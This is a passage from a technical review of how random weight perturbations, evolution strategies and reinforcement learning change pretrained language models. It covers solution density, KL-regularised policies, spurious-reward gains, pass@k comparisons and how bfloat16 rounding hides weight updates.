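δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The perturbation ε adds an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation σ to each weight. If 30 out of 500 changed models score at least 5 points higher than the original, the density at a margin of 5 points is about 0.06.

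The team set σ to 0.005 and tested the Qwen2.5 family of models, from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Density rose with model size at every margin they plotted. At a margin of zero, it rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

A margin of zero is lenient because, if noise only flipped the answers to a few borderline questions, about half of the changed models would match or beat the original by luck. The figures for the largest model are only moderately above that level, while the same noise always made the smallest model worse (0%). Part of the trend may therefore arise because larger models tolerate this amount of noise better. The rise at a margin of 5 points is stronger evidence that improvements become more common in larger models.

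Gan and Isola also asked whether the same changes help on every task. They ranked 500 changed models on seven tasks in maths, programming, story ordering and chemistry, then calculated

D = 1 − (average correlation between the rankings for two different tasks).

D is 0 if all tasks produce the same ranking and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. It rose with model size, and Gan and Isola conclude that large models are surrounded by specialists. But the rankings would also be unrelated if the models' scores differed mostly by chance, so this conclusion requires evidence that a specialist keeps its advantage on new questions.

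### What pretraining contributes

To find out where the density comes from, Gan and Isola trained a small network to predict the next value of a curve from the recent ones. Feeding each prediction back in as input extends the curve. They gave the network the start of a straight line, tried 1,000 random changes to its weights and picked the five that continued the line best.

Without pretraining, small random changes to the network's weights had almost no visible effect on its predictions. Larger changes altered the predictions, but none produced a good continuation of the line. After pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, the network often continued the line as the wrong kind of curve. Random changes then produced many different continuations, and the best ones followed the line closely. After pretraining on lines alone, the network's predictions were already almost perfect,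 and random changes hardly altered them.

All three networks had the same architecture, so the differences came from pretraining. The varied network's neighbours produced the kinds of curve it had seen in training, which are not necessarily the curves with the shortest descriptions. Improvements can be rare either because the network has learned too little or because it has nothing left to learn.

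### Guessing, selecting and voting

If good changes are common, random guessing should work as a training method. Gan and Isola's version, RandOpt, draws up to 5,000 random changes, with σ between 0.001 and 0.003, and scores each changed model on 200 training examples. The best 50 models then answer each new question by majority vote.

They compared RandOpt with PPO, evolution strategies and GRPO, an RL algorithm that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. All methods used about the same training compute. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights.

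| Task | Original | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | RandOpt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 58.4 |
| GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 58.6 | 64.1 | 64.6 | 61.9 | 68.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 69.5 | 76.3 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 75.9 |
| ROCStories (story ordering) | 54.7 | 49.0 | 56.3 | 64.5 | 56.5 |
| USPTO (chemistry) | 38.5 | 44.7 | 49.7 | 52.9 | 42.3 |

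RandOpt did best on the maths tasks but not on the others. The comparison also favours it, because it runs 50 models on every question while the other methods answer once. When PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies also used 50 votes, they all reached about 79% on Countdown with OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, compared with 85% for RandOpt. The best single changed model did substantially worse than the vote, but better than the original model.

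The RL baselines may be weak too. In this study, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.0% on Countdown after GRPO training. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tuned GRPO separately for each model and reached 51.3% with the same model. They report that the RL methods made little progress unless the learning rate and KL penalty were set precisely.

Some of RandOpt's gains come from formatting. Gan and Isola analysed its GSM8K answers with a strict checker that rejects correct numbers in the wrong format. RandOpt gained 19.0 points on questions where the original model had the right number in the wrong format and 12.3 points on questions the original model had got wrong, but lost 0.7 points on questions the original model had answered correctly. Formatting therefore accounts for about three fifths of the gross gain. These figures imply that the original model scored only about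 56% under the strict checker, well below the 79.8% in the table, so the same split may not apply to the table's smaller gain. Some of GRPO's gains also came from formatting.

### Experts or varied answers

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduced RandOpt's gains and then obtained similar ones without changing any weights. Before choosing a token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The team drew one random number for each token and added it to that token's logit at every step of every question. Each set of numbers gives the model a fixed preference for some tokens over others. As in RandOpt, they selected the best 50 sets and took a majority vote on the answers.

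They also tested voting alone, using 50 answers sampled from the unchanged model. The table shows some of their results as percentages, with 5,000 draws for each kind of change.

| Model | Task | Original | Changed weights | Changed logits | Voting alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-3-7B | Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | MATH-500 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
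| Qwen2.5-3B | Countdown | 13.7 | 53.5 | 57.1 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 12.5 | 33.2 | 40.4 | 24.9 |

Changing the weights and changing the logits gave statistically indistinguishable results on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Each method was significantly better on three of the other six. On Countdown, voting alone was enough for the stronger models, while the weakest model in the table also benefited from selection. Gan and Isola had reported only 12.8% for voting alone with Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, so their comparison made changing the weights look much more important than these results do.

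Individually, the selected models improved little on new questions. On Countdown with OLMo-3-7B, the best one gained 11 points on the selection questions but only 2.4 on new ones. Luck can produce a gap of this size. At 67% accuracy, a score on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the best of several thousand independent scores would be 11 or 12 points above the average even if all the models were equally good. Luck probably contributes somewhat less here, because every model answers the same questions and the scores are therefore not independent.

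On new questions, a sample of the selected models averaged 69.7%, models with random changes averaged 69.4%, and the original model scored 67.7%. Random changes helped slightly on average, but selecting among them added little. The directions of the selected changes were also no more related to each other than those of random changes.

These results weaken the claim about specialists but do not contradict the density measurements. Dufour and colleagues note that useful structure may still exist near the pretrained weights, and that models with more than 7 billion weights could behave differently.

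### A replication on 18 models

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, used a test that guards better against lucky selection. They drew 300 random changes at each of several noise scales, which they adjusted to how strongly the noise disturbed each model's internal signals. They scored every changed model on 32 questions, then tested the best 20 on 64 new ones. A model counted as an expert if it still wrote fluently and gained at least 10 percentage points on the new questions, or at least seven more correct answers.

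On GSM8K, the search found experts for 12 of the 18 models. The expert fraction, the share of the best 20 that passed the second test, averaged 0.20. It was 0.87 for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-9B, 0.68 for the Qwen2.5-7B base model, and at most 0.03 for ten of the models, so most of the effect comes from a minority of models. The fraction did not consistently rise with model size. It was only 0.12 for Qwen3.6-27B, although a model that already answers more than 90% of questions correctly cannot gain 10 points.

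The expert fraction covers only the 20 changes, out of 300, that did best on the first test, so it does not measure solution density. If 17 of those 20 are experts, we know only that at least 17 of the 300 changes, or about 6%, produced experts.

Gröger and colleagues offer an explanation for why random changes can produce experts, based on a simpler way of adapting a model. A shift adapter adds one learned vector to the internal signals after each layer, and the vector is the same for every input. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, shift adapters raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA, a standard method that trains a restricted change to the weight matrices. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the model can already do these tasks and only has to be put into the right state. On this account, a random change produces an expert if it happens to put the model into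 that state.

If they are right, experts should be more common where many different shifts work. The team tested this on nine other behaviours, such as answering in French, using bullet points or copying the input. They stretched, shrank and rotated each learned shift and counted how many variants kept at least half of its effect. Random search found an expert for 17% of the model-behaviour pairs in the quarter with the most working variants and for none in the quarter with the fewest. The average expert fraction overall was only 0.013, so a high density on GSM8K does not mean that random changes can easily produce any behaviour we might want.

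On GSM8K, a trained shift adapter solved some problems that the original model had not. The random experts solved 1.36 times as many of these problems as chance would predict. The median cosine between the experts' changes to the model's internal signals and the adapter's changes was only 0.23, where 1 would mean the same direction. These results support some overlap between what the experts and the adapter do, but much of what a random expert does remains unexplained.

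### Evolution strategies with few good variants

Evolution strategies also try random changes to the weights, but they combine these changes into an update and repeat. Qiu and colleagues applied this method to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion weights, using only 30 variants per step. Some earlier work had used 10,000 or more for far smaller networks. On Countdown, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 31.2% to 66.8%, compared with 55.1% for PPO and at most 54.2% for GRPO.

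Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found that the model can improve even when none of the 30 variants is better than the current model. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles, many variants were better at first. The share soon fell to about zero, but the model kept improving.

The explanation depends on the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. With d weights, almost every variant lies at a distance of about σ√d from the current model. If moving that far in any direction costs about the same amount of reward, all 30 variants get worse, but those that moved slightly in a good direction lose less. In a simplified model with a linear reward, the update has these average sizes:

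useful part = α

sideways part = α√((d − 1)/N),

where α is the step size and N the number of variants. With 7 billion weights and 30 variants, the sideways part is about 15,000 times as large as the useful part. Averaging still makes the whole update much shorter than any variant's change. With the team's settings it is about one eleventh as long, so a cost that grows with the square of the distance falls to about 1/120. The small useful part can then outweigh it.

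Solution density depends on the model's current weights and on the size of the noise. When Dailey and colleagues used smaller noise, more variants beat the current model, but training slowed because the differences between the variants' rewards became too small to measure reliably. According to *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), training also stalls if there are too few variants to provide a usable signal, and the number required depends on how finely the reward distinguishes between answers.

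*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compares evolution strategies with GRPO on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. After 100 steps on Countdown, evolution strategies reached 75.1% accuracy and GRPO reached 74.5%. Evolution strategies moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO did, in an almost perpendicular direction. Yet accuracy did not collapse anywhere along the straight line between the two solutions.

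Most of the longer weight change under evolution strategies was a random walk. The theory predicts a length of α√(dT/N) after T steps, which is about 87 for α = 0.00075, d = 4 billion weights, T = 100 steps and N = 30 variants. The measured length was 87.3. A model can evidently move a long way in most directions without losing the skill it is learning, but these movements do affect other skills. After training on four tasks in turn, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies but rose to 78.3% with GRPO.

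*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that the large sideways component makes direct evolution strategies ineffective and unstable at this scale, and proposes searching a much smaller space. Results from Qiu et al. and Hoy et al. contradict the strong form of this claim, though the loss of general knowledge is a real drawback.

Evolution strategies also leave the model with more varied answers than RL does. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) measured the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, in models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, evolution strategies typically matched RL at k = 2 and did better with more samples. With enough samples, even the original Qwen2.5 models overtook their RL-trained versions, but not the versions trained with evolution strategies. They attribute the difference to the fact that evolution strategies maximise the average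 reward over a neighbourhood of weights.

### The neighbourhood as a prior

For a pretrained model, the counterpart of the prior over functions comes from random changes around its weights θ:

P_θ(f) = ∫ 1[f_(θ+ε) = f] p(ε) dε,

where p(ε) is the density of the Gaussian noise. Solution density is the total of P_θ(f) over all functions that reach the required score. RandOpt remained near zero when Gan and Isola applied it to untrained models of every size they tried, so the prior at random initialisation would give a very misleading picture of which behaviours a fine-tuned agent can easily acquire. (A KL penalty suggests another starting prior, defined over the model's outputs instead of its weights.)

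None of these studies tested whether fine-tuning follows this local prior, which the posterior-sampling assumption would require. The noise also samples functions much further from the pretrained weights than the ones GRPO reached. In a model with 4 billion weights, noise with σ = 0.005 moves the weights by about 316, while GRPO moved them by only 1.0 in the first stage of the experiment by Hoy and colleagues.

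As with random controllers, a high density of good solutions is not by itself evidence of simplicity bias. For example, if a model loses points only because it omits a required answer marker, every weight change that restores the marker counts as a solution, however complicated its other effects are. None of these studies measured both the complexity of the sampled behaviours and how often each one occurs.

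Any such measurement should also take the pretrained model as given, and shift adapters are one way to do this. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a shift adapter has about 40,000 trainable numbers, compared with 9.2 million for the standard LoRA, so a task that it can learn has a fairly short description given the model. When Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters on the answers of random GSM8K experts, the adapters kept 48% of the experts' improvement, so about half of the improvement has a short description. To test for simplicity bias, researchers would also have to train shift adapters on the answers of models whose random changes did not improve the score, and check whether the behaviours with the shortest descriptions are also the most common.

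## The pretrained model as the starting prior in reinforcement learning

With a KL penalty, the starting prior is the probability the base model gives each output. This prior is easier to study than the one from random weight changes, because we can calculate a text's probability directly from the base model. We can also write down exactly how rewards should change that probability.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

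Let π₀(x) be the probability that the base model produces an output x, and let r(x) be the reward for that output. KL-regularised RL looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π‖π₀).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's outputs. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the same outputs, and β sets the price of moving away from the base model. To find the best policy, define

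π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z. If we substitute this for the reward in J, the π₀ terms cancel and leave

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*, the base policy multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1.

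Suppose a maths problem has two correct solutions, which the base model produces with probabilities 10^(−2) and 10^(−5). If both earn the same reward, the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 1,000 to 1. With β = 0.1, a reward of 1 for each solution and 0 for everything else, the probability of the common solution rises from 1% to 99.5% and that of the rare one from 0.001% to 0.1%. The rare solution becomes more likely than the common one only if its reward is higher by more than β ln 1,000, which is about 0.69 here.

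*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π* is the posterior. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward, even if the base model could produce many other good outputs. If rewards are 1 for success and 0 for failure, then as β approaches zero, π* becomes the base model's distribution restricted to successes. We obtained the classifier posterior P(f)/P(S) in the same way, by discarding the functions that failed, but π* is a distribution over single outputs rather than whole functions.

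*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's trajectories. The proof assumes that training can produce any distribution over trajectories. If the environment is random, the agent can change its actions but not the odds of how the environment responds to them, so it may be unable to reach π* exactly.

Training may also fall short of π* because it can only reinforce solutions that the model samples. With eight attempts at a problem per round, a model would produce the rare solution about once in 12,500 rounds, so even a much higher reward for it might never have any effect. The penalty may also matter less than the formula suggests. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping training once the KL divergence reaches a chosen limit.

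### RL's Razor

Many recent training runs use no KL penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that RL tends to stay close to the base model even without one. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-weight robot-control model on picking up a can in a simulator. For each task, they trained some models with GRPO and others with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. The GRPO runs rewarded only success and had no KL penalty.

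The team trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between the new task and old skills, such as general knowledge and programming. With RL, old skills stayed nearly unchanged as performance on the new task improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but lost old skills, most sharply in maths.

To find out what determines forgetting, they built a task small enough that they could train a network on it to convergence many times. A three-layer network had to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many different output distributions achieved perfect accuracy. They first trained the network on this task and on images of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

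A quadratic function of the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and RL and supervised runs fell on the same curve. In the language models, it explained 71%. The size of the weight changes explained only 34% to 58% in the small task. The share of weights changed did not explain forgetting, since the apparent sparsity of RL updates disappeared with 32-bit numbers.

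A further experiment provides better evidence of cause. The team calculated which labels would solve the digit task perfectly with the smallest KL divergence. A network trained on these labels with supervised learning forgot even less than the RL networks. Supervised training on an RL network's own outputs matched RL. The distribution the network learns therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm used to train it.

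Unlike ordinary supervised fine-tuning, RL trains on the model's own outputs and learns from failures as well as successes. On the chemistry task, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while a method that used both good and bad answers from other sources behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The small KL divergence therefore comes from training on the model's own outputs.

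Shenfeld and colleagues explain this with the following result. If we sample from π₀ and keep only the successes, we get the perfect policy with the smallest KL(π‖π₀), which is also the limit of π* as β approaches zero. They prove that policy-gradient training converges to this policy under certain conditions, including that the available policies form a convex set. Large networks need not meet this condition. The theorem also concerns KL(π‖π₀), whereas the best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀‖π). In the small task, however, KL(π‖π₀) predicted forgetting almost as well (R² = 0.93).

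Preferring a small KL(π‖π₀) does little to preserve rare solutions. In the example with two solutions, the perfect policy closest to π₀ has a KL divergence of 4.604 nats. A policy that always gives the common solution has a divergence of 4.605 nats, and one that always gives the rare solution has a divergence of 11.5 nats.

Plain gradient steps can even make a rare solution rarer. Suppose the model has a separate score for each answer, and an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. The gradient raises a correct answer's score in proportion to its probability, so the common solution's score initially rises 1,000 times as fast as the rare one's. If the remaining probability is spread over many wrong answers, by the time the common solution has risen from 1% to 99%, the rare one has fallen from 10^(−5) to about 10^(−7), even though it would always earn the full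 reward.

### Closeness is not simplicity

A simple policy can still have a large KL divergence from the base model. Answering "0" to every question takes only a few words to describe, but a base model that tries to solve each problem would almost never do it. A complicated behavior adds nothing to the divergence if the base model already has it.

The two preferences agree where the base model gives simpler outputs a higher probability. A code built from the base model would need about −log₂ π₀(x) bits for an output x, which is 6.6 bits for the common solution and 16.6 for the rare one. KL-regularised RL therefore favours outputs that are short in this code. GPT-3 gave higher probabilities to simpler number sequences, so for such sequences the base model's code and a general measure of complexity would often favour the same output. They would disagree about a famous speech that a language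 model may have memorised, because no very short program produces the speech.

Like the complexity scores for classifiers, KL divergence depends on the inputs used to measure it. A policy that has learned a general rule and one that has memorised the right responses to those inputs can have the same KL divergence, whereas a preference for simple functions could distinguish between them.

### Gains from random rewards

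If rewards are random, every output has the same expected reward, so the formula returns the base model unchanged, just as Bayes' rule leaves a prior unchanged when the evidence is uninformative. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, nevertheless obtained large gains on MATH-500 by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on random rewards. The model scored 49.4% before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain (percentage points) |
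| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewards for wrong answers and random rewards nearly always failed to help models from the Llama and OLMo families. Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to a habit they call code reasoning. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with any of the weak or false rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more.

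To change the habit directly, the team also made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised its score to 64.4% without any training, but the same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. When the team withheld rewards from answers containing code, rewarding the format no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Rewarding wrong answers still helped, so code reasoning is only part of the explanation.

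Clipping in GRPO probably explains how random rewards can strengthen a habit. It stops the algorithm from increasing a token's probability once that probability has grown by a set proportion. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before clipping applies, whereas a token at 0.9 can never reach the limit. Clipping therefore restricts increases less for tokens that are already likely. When clipping was removed, random rewards no longer improved scores reliably, and scores rose or fell by chance depending on the random seed.

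Clipping can favor the base model's habits more strongly than the Bayesian formula does. Under the formula, if two solutions earn equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model, but clipping can increase it in favor of the solution that was already more likely. The habit that became more common was also far from the simplest, since working through a problem in code and inventing the output is more elaborate than just giving an answer.

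Other researchers suspect that Qwen had already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to such contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that false rewards activate memorised answers. Shao and colleagues' results give this some support. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on AIME 2024, a maths contest, but on the 2025 contest, which took place after the model's training data ended, rewards not based on the correct answer changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. However, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that its authors believe Qwen had not seen, and it also concludes that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are. Contamination and clipping could both contribute to the gains, because a memorised answer is another output to which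 the base model assigns high probability.

Training with true rewards also made the model better at solving problems in ordinary language. Code reasoning became more common at first, then declined as this ability improved. The later version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using random or false rewards as a control in RL experiments and testing on several model families.

### Whether RL adds abilities

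A stricter test of the base model's influence is whether RL can solve problems that the base model fails in many attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With 256 attempts, a model that succeeds 1% of the time on each has a 92% chance of solving the problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RL-trained versions on maths, programming and visual problems. The RL models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about 9 points with 128 attempts. Hayes and colleagues observed the same reversal for RL on GSM8K. Wu,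 Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, also found that after RL, more questions lost a verified solution than gained one.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The base model also gave high probabilities to the RL model's answers, but this check covered only two problems. Supervised training on a stronger model's answers did raise pass@k at every k, as we would expect if new solutions must come from outside the model's own samples.

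Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.001) left pass@1 about the same but greatly reduced pass@128. KL(π‖π₀) changes little when a rare solution disappears, which makes the drop less surprising, even though we might expect staying close to the base model to preserve variety.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) object in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling average can hide new abilities. During ordinary RL, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more became unsolvable. A few of the new successes could be luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256.

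They attribute the losses to training on problems that the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, it would almost certainly solve it within 256, so further training on that problem can only narrow the range of answers. Their method, BBG, therefore focuses on problems with no successful attempts, where it makes the sampled wrong answers less likely. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in per cent, with REINFORCE as the standard RL method.

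| Benchmark | Base, 1 attempt | BBG, 1 attempt | Base, 256 attempts | REINFORCE, 256 attempts | BBG, 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

BBG prevents the losses, but there is little evidence that it goes beyond the base model. The only large gain is 10 points on AIME, which amounts to three problems.

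The clearest case of a new ability comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights never succeeded in 128 attempts. RL with a reward only for complete solutions failed, because the model produced none to reinforce. Training worked when it started with partial rewards for each test that a program passed, then switched to rewards for complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then jumped, and it eventually solved all of the test puzzles.

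A controlled study by Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, suggests when such gains are possible. They pretrained small models on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. On these problems, RL improved first-attempt accuracy but never pass@128. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42 points when RL used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve. Skills carried over to a new kind of story problem only if pretraining had included some simple examples of it, and about 1% of the data was enough but 0.1% was not.

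Longer training has mixed effects. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, a study of prolonged RL, as evidence of progress on puzzles that the base model did badly on. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that a short run mostly taught a small Qwen model to format its answers. After 2,000 more steps, accuracy with formatting ignored rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. This improvement is real but not necessarily a new ability, because in a separate test the base model could solve all 29 problems that RL had apparently fixed when given 64 attempts. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, training for 20 epochs instead of 5 raised the average single-attempt score on two benchmarks by only 0.4 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.6 points.

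Other results from 2026 also depend on what the model learned before RL. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised pass@32, whereas RL after supervised fine-tuning on the same questions mostly made existing solutions more reliable. However, 32 attempts may be too few to show the reversal Yue and colleagues found. In *Select and Improve* (2026), some models learned from supervised examples to reason both forwards and backwards, then learned through RL which method suited each problem. Models that had learned only one method did not discover the other.

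*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making existing steps more reliable can be enough to let a model solve new tasks. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole task about once in a million attempts, so pass@256 is practically zero. If RL on shorter tasks raises the reliability of each step to 90%, the model completes the whole task 12% of the time, even though the base model could already do every step. An agent that takes many actions in a row can therefore gain substantial new abilities while still strongly preferring the base model's habits.

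## How many weights reinforcement learning changes in a language model

RL fine-tuning tends to keep a model's outputs close to those of the base model. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that most of the weights also had the same value after RL as before. If changing few weights meant changing behaviour in a simple way, this finding would be evidence of a simplicity bias in RL training. However, later measurements suggest that much of the result comes from numerical rounding.

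### The small subnetwork

Mukherjee and colleagues compared released models before and after fine-tuning. They defined update sparsity as

sparsity = 1 − (number of changed weights) / (total number of weights),

and counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 10^(−5). RL left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15%. Their RL methods included DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that went through about 8,000 steps of RL without any supervised fine-tuning first, had a sparsity of 86.0%. The changes were spread fairly evenly over the layers, and the matrices of changes had nearly full rank.

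The team then retrained the starting model, updating only the weights that had changed in the first run. With DPO, 94.0% of the weights ended at the same value as in the first run, compared with 90.5% for PRIME, an RL algorithm that also scores intermediate steps. The restricted PRIME model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, while the PRIME model from the first run scored 69.8%.

This match is partly built into the experiment, because the second run froze every weight outside the subnetwork, or about 80% of the weights in the PRIME run. Of the other 20%, only about half ended at the same value. All the weights matched when the team raised the tolerance to 10^(−4), but that tolerance is about 1% of the size of a typical weight and could hide much of what RL changed.

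The subnetworks also overlapped between runs. Two DPO runs with different random seeds each changed 36.7% of the weights. About 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 36.7% expected if the positions were unrelated. Some overlap remained when the seed, data and algorithm all differed.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on data close to what the model would write, since a model needs little adjustment to learn from outputs to which it already assigns high probability. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, whereas DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged. A KL penalty and gradient clipping made almost no difference (69.8% of weights were unchanged with them and 68.8% without). But the team did not always know the settings used to train the released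 models, including the learning rate, which turned out to have a large effect on sparsity.

### Updates lost to rounding

Most language models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. It has only 128 values between one power of two and the next, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. If an update is much smaller than the gap, the stored weight usually rounds back to its old value.

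*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured this effect in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. At each training step, about 99% of the gradients were non-zero, yet about 99% of the weights kept the same 16-bit value. Rounding typically leaves the 16-bit value of a weight w unchanged if the update is smaller than about |w|/256. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by its recent size, so a typical step is about as large as the learning rate regardless of the gradient's size.

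Take a weight of 0.02 and a learning rate of 3 × 10^(−6), the rate in these experiments. The threshold is

0.02 / 256 ≈ 7.8 × 10^(−5),

so the step is about 26 times too small to show. A single step would typically show only in weights smaller than about 0.0008, and 95% to 98% of the weights in these models are larger than that. RL usually requires low learning rates because higher ones make it unstable. Supervised fine-tuning tolerates higher rates, which could account for part of the contrast that Mukherjee and colleagues found.

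Most training systems add every update, including the hidden ones, to a 32-bit master copy of the weights and round the result to 16 bits only to run the model. The 16-bit value of the 0.02 weight would then change after about 26 steps in the same direction. If the steps went up and down at random, the weight's typical distance from its starting value would grow only with the square root of the number of steps, so the change would take about 26², or nearly 700, steps.

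Without a higher-precision master copy of the weights, rounding permanently discards small updates. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) argue in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* that the share of weights that change in systems without a master copy is roughly proportional to the learning rate. Rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average update correct, avoids losing the small updates.

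Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) directly compared number formats in *SparseRL-Sync*. They used GRPO to train a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights and measured the share of weights that changed at each step.

| Number format | Weights changed per step (%) |
| --- | --- |
| 32-bit | 99.46 |
| FP16 (16-bit, finer gaps than bfloat16) | 2.43 |
| bfloat16 | 0.61 |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 0.07 |

When they trained the same model as an agent, each step changed 99.7% of the 32-bit weights and 0.7% of the bfloat16 weights. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that updates stopped being sparse with 32-bit numbers. Their 32-bit models performed as well as the 16-bit ones, so RL does not need sparse updates to get its results.

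### Measuring whole runs again

Even if each step changes few weights, a whole run can change many, because different steps can change different weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, measured whole runs again with a test suited to bfloat16. A fixed tolerance of 10^(−5) can miss real changes in small weights, such as a weight that doubles from 10^(−6) to 2 × 10^(−6). The new test counts a weight as unchanged only if it differs by no more than 0.1% of its size, which in bfloat16 means that the stored value must be identical.

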